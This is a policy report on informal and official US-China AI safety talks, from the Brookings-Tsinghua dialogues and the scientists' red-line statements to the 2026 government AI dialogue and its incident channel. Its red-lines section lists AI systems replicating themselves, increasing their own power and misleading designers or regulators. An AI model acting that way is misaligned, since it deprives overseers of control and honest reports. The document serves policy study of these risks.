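# Informal AI safety talks between the United States and China, and the prospects for commitments on frontier AI

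## What counts as an informal AI safety dialogue?

In informal AI safety talks, people from the United States and China discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without negotiating a binding agreement. Experts from universities, think tanks and companies have held such talks since 2019. Government officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed talks in 2026. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a standing forum, though they have not negotiated a treaty on AI. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue for short), and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only AI that surpasses humans.

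The United States and China are also rivals in AI. According to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), in the weeks before the September summit the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying American models and threatened sanctions, while the Chinese government derided American limits on chip exports. Meanwhile, an informal network of think tanks and universities was bringing together experts from both countries to discuss the dangers they share. It is unclear whether such talks can lead to commitments on which capabilities the most advanced AI models may have and who may use them.

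### The tracks, and two senses of "informal"

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) uses "safety dialogue" for any event that brings together stakeholders from a range of countries to discuss AI safety. This includes both workshops of computer scientists and meetings of diplomats, which can lead to very different outcomes. Diplomats sort such meetings into "tracks" according to who attends and whom they represent.

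Track 1 talks are between officials acting for their governments. The U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* describes them as taking place through formal channels, such as written documents, visits and summits. Track 2 talks are between experts who have no government authority to negotiate. Fraser's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2012) traces the term to Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who in 1981 wanted a name for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations that might help resolve their conflict. Track 1.5 talks include both officials, usually in a private capacity, and outside experts. Fraser also counts talks as Track 1.5 when outsiders attend under something close to instructions from their governments. This matters for China, where many of the experts work for state institutions.

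Experts at a Track 2 meeting can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot make commitments for their governments. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), explains that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 talks carry official weight, but participants can go beyond their governments' talking points, test ideas before anyone has to defend them in public, and keep communicating when official talks break down. These talks can affect policy only if someone takes the ideas to people in government through a briefing, a memo or a published article, a step specialists call "transfer". One risk of transfer, which Fraser takes from the Canadian scholar Peter Jones, is that a Track 2 group can get too close to government and lose the independence that made it useful.

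So far, "informal" has meant that the participants have no authority to negotiate. In the American–Chinese case, it can also describe Track 1 talks in which officials who have that authority meet only to exchange views. Before the leaders' summit of May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued for this kind of meeting in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. They wanted government technical experts to build a common understanding of AI's risks and possible countermeasures, without negotiating specific outcomes.

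### Four cases

The talks between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing are the clearest example of Track 2. They began in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 and use the Track 2 label themselves in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from the Tsinghua centre. The talks continued through the two years when the governments held no AI dialogue, serving the backup role that USIP describes.

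Two private meetings in 2023 are harder to classify. In July and October, scientists and policy experts from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the Chinese side came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, a mediation organisation called the Shaikh Group led the talks, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Neither account shows that anyone present had authority to negotiate, so Track 2 is the best label, though Track 1.5 would be more accurate if the Chinese participants had instructions. Contact of this kind continues. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*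 (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was Track 1. Senior White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the envoys met behind closed doors to lay out their national approaches to AI, according to the Associated Press's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). The meeting was informal only in that no text was up for negotiation. Singer, who runs Track 2 talks for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts it as a failure. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese government sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.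 His account is American, but the mismatch he describes shows that officials can have all the authority they need and still arrive to discuss different subjects.

The SI Dialogue of 2026 is also Track 1. The two countries set it up to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither document gives the forum a mandate to draft rules.

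The SI Dialogue is less purely conversational than that phrase suggests. Both documents also record an agreement to create an incident channel, through which each government would alert the other to a serious AI incident. The first dialogue on AI took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides were bargaining over tariffs in the same round. Officials who discuss AI in that setting can offer concessions on other issues, which university researchers cannot.

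### The models that the talks are about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model of 2024 would not count as one in late 2026. This makes the term awkward for diplomats, because an agreement on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and a list of named models would soon be out of date.

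Training a model produces a set of numbers, its parameters or "weights", which determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a user. An open-weight model's weights are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing requests. Chinese developers are especially strong in open-weight models, among them Kimi K3, and the Chinese government uses open models in its diplomacy. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia.

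An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Singer compares evaluations to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, but notes that a model, unlike a car, changes after testing when its developer updates it, and that users keep discovering abilities the testers missed. In "red teaming", one common method, testers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault before release. Evaluations can also compare models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite one in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, said in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation from May 2026, that Chinese companies' tests for such frontier risks were nowhere near the level of American ones. In his view, Chinese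 companies do little voluntary testing because they already face heavy compulsory regulation, while American companies had few compulsory duties and put their effort into voluntary tests.

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and large internet companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. The exact gap is uncertain. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, assumed a lag of nine months for the sake of argument, and in the same conversation he allowed for anything from six to eighteen. Semafor reported after the May summit that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI. But a lead of months is short compared with the time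 diplomacy takes. An ability that worries American officials one spring may well exist in a Chinese model by the next, perhaps one that is free to download.

American officials faced roughly this situation after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find unknown flaws in software, and limited its release. Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who finds one before the maker does can break in while no repair exists. Finding such flaws used to take scarce experts a great deal of time, and this scarcity protected banks, hospitals and power companies as much as their defences did. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uncovered vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. This ability can help criminals exploit flaws as well as help defenders repair them.

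Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had openly mocked AI safety, but that the administration began to take it seriously in the month after Anthropic started briefing on what Mythos could do. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by early May the administration was considering having the government review new models before release.

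The Chinese government's reaction is much less clear. Some people who deal with Chinese agencies told Sheehan that officials there played Mythos down as one more cyber problem, while others told him that officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk. He thought the American side was pushing to put AI on the May agenda. This evidence doesn't support the claim that Mythos alarmed both governments equally. Schneider explained that China did have reason for concern, because by the time a Chinese company builds a comparable model, other countries may have repaired their systems, leaving Chinese water plants and factories among the easiest targets for criminals.

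### From a discussion to a treaty

News reports often say that the two countries have "agreed" on something about AI, which can mean anything from a polite conversation to a legal duty.

In a discussion, each side states its views and neither takes on an obligation. The Geneva meeting of 2024 was one.

A shared understanding goes further, since both sides say they hold the same principle. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping reached one on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, calls it a clear red line, but also writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two sides still have to identify red lines both can accept. So the principle leaves open which uses of AI it rules out. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that President Donald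 Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one participant's description of a conversation, so it carries less weight than a statement that both governments publish.

A political commitment is a public text that governments endorse and expect one another to respect, though it is not legally binding. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) gives the main example in AI, the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The declaration says that "particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI" and names misuse and loss of control among them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024)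 lists the declaration alongside statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The scientists' statements can be worded similarly and are often bolder, but they commit only the people who signed them.

A treaty binds its parties in international law and may let each of them check that the others comply. The United States and China have no treaty on AI, but the Cold War provides an example. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors. Fraser notes that the Nobel committee recognised the role of the Pugwash Conferences, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists that began in 1957, in laying the groundwork for this treaty and several others, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, when the conferences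 shared the Peace Prize in 1995.

 

The committee credited the scientists with groundwork, but that does not show that the treaties would have failed without them. Informal talks can also take years to lead to a treaty. The Test Ban Treaty came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, and the missile treaty came thirty years after it. In each case, officials with authority had to take over and negotiate the text.

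## What have unofficial talks between experts achieved?

Unofficial talks have kept American and Chinese experts in contact since 2019 and have produced shared definitions, as well as proposals that officials can use. It is harder to show that the talks changed what either government did. Most of the evidence comes from people who took part and believe in the work.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

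The series that Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began in 2019 mainly brings together former officials and academics. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense under President Biden, has led the American delegation in recent years, according to a Brookings event transcript (2025). Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is a prominent member of the Chinese side. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, she writes that Track 2 talks between the two countries have "continued quietly" and have covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop.

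The delegations talk in private but publish some of the results. They have issued three reports on AI terminology, and in 2026 members of both delegations published a set of essays on how criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, wrote the lead essay, and one American and two Chinese participants replied. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common limits on the help that models give with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so that attackers cannot switch to whichever country has the laxer models. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and to set up emergency channels, which would help if, for example, a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

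All three replies support cooperation, but they disagree about what it would take. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings warns that biological laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than weapons that require large, distinctive buildings. He doubts that technical measures will be enough while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. The other two replies come from the Chinese side. Qi Haotian prefers small steps against specific kinds of misuse, and worries that broad restrictions on the spread of AI would hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks two countries cannot solve the problem alone, because AI is far cheaper and easier to copy than nuclear technology.

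Zheng adds that the two countries should aim to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors rather than constrain each other's AI development. A future commitment on frontier models could meet this condition by restricting who may use them, but limits on their capabilities would probably constrain development. American officials can learn from the essays where Chinese objections are likely to start, which a joint communiqué might have hidden.

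### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve scientists from many countries, so they are not strictly American–Chinese talks. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work in the West, founded them with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises them. The discussions are private, but the participants sign their conclusions and publish them in full.

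The Oxford statement, which appears in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, along with all its copies. It was the Beijing meeting of March 2024 that said what the lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

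- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and are helping;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties against biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
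- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Three of these lines limit what a system is *able* to do, which is much stricter than limiting what it does. A model trained to refuse to attack a bank may still be able to do so, and under the Beijing wording that ability alone would cross the line. To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems would stay within the limits. Participants at the Venice meeting developed this into a "safety assurance framework". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that developers make their case to their own national authorities, and that an international body could later set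 standards and use access to markets as an incentive to comply.

The Shanghai meeting took place around the World AI Conference of July 2025, which Premier Li Qiang opened, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. The meeting's statement called on governments and researchers to keep AI systems under human control, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

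By the London meeting of April 2026, the scientists were more worried about near-term misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in Chinese and English. The scientists predict that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity will have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They ask governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds, levels of measured ability that would trigger testing before release and sometimes a delay. They want these thresholds backed by a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Under their proposals, developers would also verify the identity of anyone using the models most capable of cyberattacks, and give trusted defenders early access to such models so they could repair flaws. For open-weight models, the scientists recommend research into removing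 dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

The London statement says that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate. It is also closer than the Beijing statement to what the two governments might accept, since much of it concerns who can use dangerous abilities. But the change is partly a retreat in response to advances in AI. In 2024 the scientists wanted no system to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Two years later they wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. Whether these systems exceed the 2024 limit depends on how much a person directs the attack, but the limit did not stop developers from building them.

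### Meetings with companies in the room

The two Geneva meetings of 2023, between Western company researchers and Chinese experts, were much more secretive. The press learned of them from unnamed participants, and the meetings produced no known public statement. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's account of the Financial Times report, the participants said they had discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research. One negotiator said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. So the governments probably knew about the meetings, though that does not show that they acted on anything said there.

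Another source told the Financial Times that international standards on AI safety were impossible without an agreement between "this group of actors". That claim seems too strong. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, so the group could not have spoken for the companies that would have to apply the standards in China.

Unofficial talks can increase suspicion as well as understanding. In April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment hosted a Track 2 dialogue in Singapore. telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying the New York Times, reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials there for access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic refused. News of the request reached the White House National Security Council within weeks and alarmed its officials. Unnamed American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly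 approved the request, but the report cites no Chinese confirmation.

### Newer and revived series

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues noted in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that the number of Track 2 dialogues had grown since the 2023 Bletchley summit. Singapore held international scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, where Chinese and Western scientists took part as individuals. The second exchange led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which is meant to steer public and private money towards safety research, a more modest goal than limiting what companies build.

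Other series of talks treat AI as one subject among several. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. Former officials met experts from universities, think tanks and industry, and their agenda included semiconductors. The discussion was off the record, but the two sides published a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs a dialogue on economics that also covers AI.

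Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and New America, told NPR that she had joined several "very substantive" Track 2 talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She said people could be candid because they did not have to reach a consensus that would become public. This helps the talks, but it also leaves outsiders with no text to compare with later government policy.

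### How ideas can reach a government

The two sides need to know that they are using words in the same way before they can compare policies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When an American engineer talks about AI safety, he or she may mean loss of control, while a Chinese official who hears the translation may think of hackers or political content. Work on terminology can clear up such confusion before officials meet. But there is no public sign that negotiators have used the three Brookings–Tsinghua reports, so their effect is unknown.

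Once participants understand each other, they can use unofficial talks to try out a proposal. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, explained why this is useful in Brookings' podcast conversation *From Geneva* (2026). He said that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies but outside experts do, and that governments can deny any connection with an idea that goes badly.

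The clearest account of this process concerns military contacts, not AI. China cut off talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the United States used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about which topics the military talks could cover, and at what level, if they resumed. It then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart military talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

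Beran is a better source than most because she was in government and describes what officials did with the talks. But she is not neutral, since she is about to become president of the National Committee, which runs several Track 2 series. In her example, the ideas came from the government, which used Track 2 to test them. The talks would have been of little use if officials had not already wanted to resume contact.

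Participants can also carry ideas into government. In the United States, experts often move in and out of government, so a member of a Track 2 delegation may return to office after an election. In China, ideas are more likely to reach the government through experts who advise officials. On the second day of IDAIS-Beijing, scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, then the parent organisation of the Safe AI Forum. The announcement does not identify the officials or any decision they took afterwards.

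More independent evidence comes from research on the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese AI figures then attended the Bletchley summit and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In Carnegie's account, their participation made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. This supports the idea that foreign contacts can strengthen one side of a domestic debate. But Bletchley was a government summit and the statement was public, so neither shows that closed Track 2 meetings had the same effect.

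A final possible benefit is having someone to call in a crisis. Xiao warns that governments may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An expert who has known a counterpart for years could ask what happened and pass on the answer. This is plausible, but no publicly known AI crisis has tested it, and a professor may not know what the army or a company has done.

Chan's essay, published by early May 2026, proposed emergency channels months before the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. This timing is consistent with experts having influenced officials. However, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and any diplomat worried about AI accidents could have thought of a similar one.

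### Did the talks prepare the 2024 official meeting?

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–Tsinghua series of talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which they say focused on military uses of AI. This is the best-known claim about what the series achieved, but they give no evidence for it.

The official American account of the meeting differs. Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, says that the meeting covered "AI risk and safety" and followed the Woodside summit, where Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for government experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Watson names six Chinese government and party bodies. She lists neither country's defence ministry, which is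 hard to reconcile with a meeting focused on military AI. Her statement does not mention Track 2, but governments rarely credit unofficial talks in public, so the omission proves little by itself.

Criticism of the official meeting from a member of the Track 2 group is more damaging to the claim. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast. In his view, the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also say that the meeting stalled, and blame the make-up of the delegations.

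By then the experts had been talking for more than four years. If they had prepared the meeting in any practical sense, each government should at least have known what the other wanted to discuss. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that the talks may have made AI risk familiar to some officials and that this could have helped the leaders agree at Woodside to hold a meeting.

The case that unofficial talks helped is somewhat stronger for the leaders' statement of November 2024 on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". Unlike in the Geneva case, the experts had discussed the same issue that the leaders later agreed on. But Shanahan is also a participant, and his claim that the agreement would have been impossible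 without the talks would need evidence from the officials who drafted the statement.

Hass says that progress in the dialogue has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. This pattern makes the value of the talks hard to measure, because supporters can describe a year without results as preparation.

### The comparison with Pugwash

Supporters often cite the Cold War as proof that talks between scientists can work. The IDAIS-Beijing statement says that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert a nuclear catastrophe. The Pugwash conferences are the usual example, and a case from 1962 shows them at their best.

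In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. A country might cheat by testing underground, but the Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, known as "black boxes", that would record tremors and reveal a secret test. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy in December. But the governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

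An unofficial proposal reached the top of the Soviet government within months but failed to settle the issue it was designed for. The Cuban missile crisis that October had also frightened both leaders, giving them another reason to want a treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), still credits contacts between scientists with real influence on Soviet policy, including the decision to accept limits on missile defences. He found that outsiders had few ways into the centralised Soviet system, but that their ideas could quickly become policy once a top leader adopted them. If China works in a similar way, years without visible results would not prove that the talks had failed, and the outcome would depend heavily on a few people.

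Several of the Pugwash scientists advised the governments that owned the nuclear weapons and laboratories, an advantage that most participants in AI talks lack. Jerome Wiesner attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. As Edelman points out, private companies largely invented AI, with a lot of help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. A professor or former official may not know what a company's newest model can do or how the company tested it.

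Inviting company researchers would fill this gap, but they have commercial secrets to protect, and explaining how a safeguard works might help a competitor or an attacker. Dangerous AI abilities are also harder to detect from a distance than underground explosions. An explosion shakes the ground, which distant instruments can pick up, but a dangerous ability inside an AI model gives off no such signal.

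MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the comparison is imperfect, but point out that the Cold War rivals worked together on ways to check arms agreements. They suggest that China and the United States could similarly exchange methods for testing models. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, is more sceptical. When he was asked at a Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

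### Are the participants independent, and does anyone listen to them?

A common objection is that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state, while the American ones have little influence on theirs.

The Chinese participants are close to the state, and much of what they publish fits their government's positions. Qi's concern for developing countries and Zheng's preference for the United Nations are familiar themes in Chinese diplomacy. Concordia AI, introducing Chinese experts' comments on Trump's visit in May 2026, explained that such views are not official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. Americans should therefore be careful about treating agreement in a meeting as independent scientific judgement, since it may only show what the Chinese government will tolerate. That is still useful to know when preparing official talks, and the Soviet scientists at Pugwash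 were not independent either.

Some evidence of Chinese concern about AI safety also comes from outside the talks. In a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Researchers can have many reasons to publish, but they are unlikely to have written all these papers to impress their American counterparts.

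The Americans' influence depends on who is in office. Kahl served under Biden, so his contacts are probably less useful under Trump. Edelman concedes that Track 2 can never have more access than official talks, and hopes only that it contributes better ideas. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that Track 2 talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground, but need some support from both governments to work.

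Chan, whose essay is among the most concrete products of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, also thinks that official talks are needed. According to China Daily, he told the Brookings event in October 2026 that these talks matter because they bring a "green light from the top in China". Experts could still take on questions that officials are not ready to negotiate. For example, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao wants to extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other powerful strategic weapons, and proposes that Track 2 groups start by working out which weapons it should cover.

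## What have the two governments said and agreed?

The two governments have agreed in writing on very little about AI. By early December 2026, both had recorded that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials from the two countries should hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and that there should be a channel for communicating about incidents. Officials have also described other understandings, including one on military decisions, but each rests on only one government's account.

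The United States and China rarely sign a joint text on AI. After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own selective account, called a readout. If both readouts contain the same point, readers can reasonably treat it as jointly stated. A point that appears in only one readout, or only in an official's interview, shows how that side wants the public to see the meeting. Reports from unnamed sources are weaker evidence still, because readers cannot tell who is speaking or why.

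### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The official contacts began on 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside. Both governments' readouts recorded an intention to hold government talks on AI. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither readout contained such a pledge.

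The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer's complaint that the Chinese government sent foreign-policy specialists to a technical discussion seems only partly right. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, in place of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. But the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency also took part. The American delegation, led by the White House and the State Department, included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. Both delegations therefore had some relevant expertise, and the mismatch was mainly in their leadership, with Chinese diplomats who handle relations with the United States facing American officials who handle the security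 risks of technology.

In their readouts, the United States described the discussion as "candid and constructive", and China described it as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans also recorded a complaint about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese recorded one about American restrictions on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, which the United States did not endorse. The two sides issued no joint statement and began no joint project. They agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks, that it needs some form of global governance, and that they were willing to keep talking.

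Biden and Xi addressed nuclear weapons six months later, at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need "to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese readout included the same point. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. The sentence on human control does not mention AI, but this is a fair reading of it in context.

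The statement is narrow. A president could make the final decision and still depend on software that identifies an incoming missile and recommends a response within minutes. The leaders set no rule for such software and created no way to check either country's command system.

It is also unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the nuclear statement. The meeting did come before the statement, but that is also consistent with Shanahan's claim that years of unofficial talks made the statement possible. Neither government is known to have said who first proposed it.

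### Two years without an AI dialogue

After Geneva the governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected a new dialogue on AI safety, but Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about the idea. Negotiations that touched on AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

In early 2026 several well-connected people in China asked for the talks to resume. At the World Economic Forum in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue. In February Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Just before Trump's visit in May, the official newspaper People's Daily named AI safety and climate change as challenges that the two countries share.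 AI Safety China takes these statements, none of which was a formal offer from the government, as a sign that Chinese policy circles were open to talks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and both sides confirmed afterwards that there would be talks on AI. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced that the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced anything by then, and the American confirmation came from television interviews.

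Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Trump was less definite when Fox News asked him about guardrails. He said that he and Xi had discussed them, but that they were "a little hard" to propose while the two countries were competing. Moments later he added that "we want to have some guardrails".

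Both governments have said that the leaders agreed to hold talks, but only Bessent mentioned a focus on non-state actors. Guo spoke only of developing AI and governing it better. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a wider agenda when he suggested that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent also said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable the Chinese government had not confirmed. The talks began about eighteen weeks after the visit.

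### New York, September 2026

The first report of a date came on 4 September, when Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the preparations as saying that the governments planned to discuss AI safety in the middle of the month, with Bessent leading for the United States. Three days later, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this. Mao Ning, another of its spokespeople, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a report on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The sources were right about Bessent and nearly right about the date.

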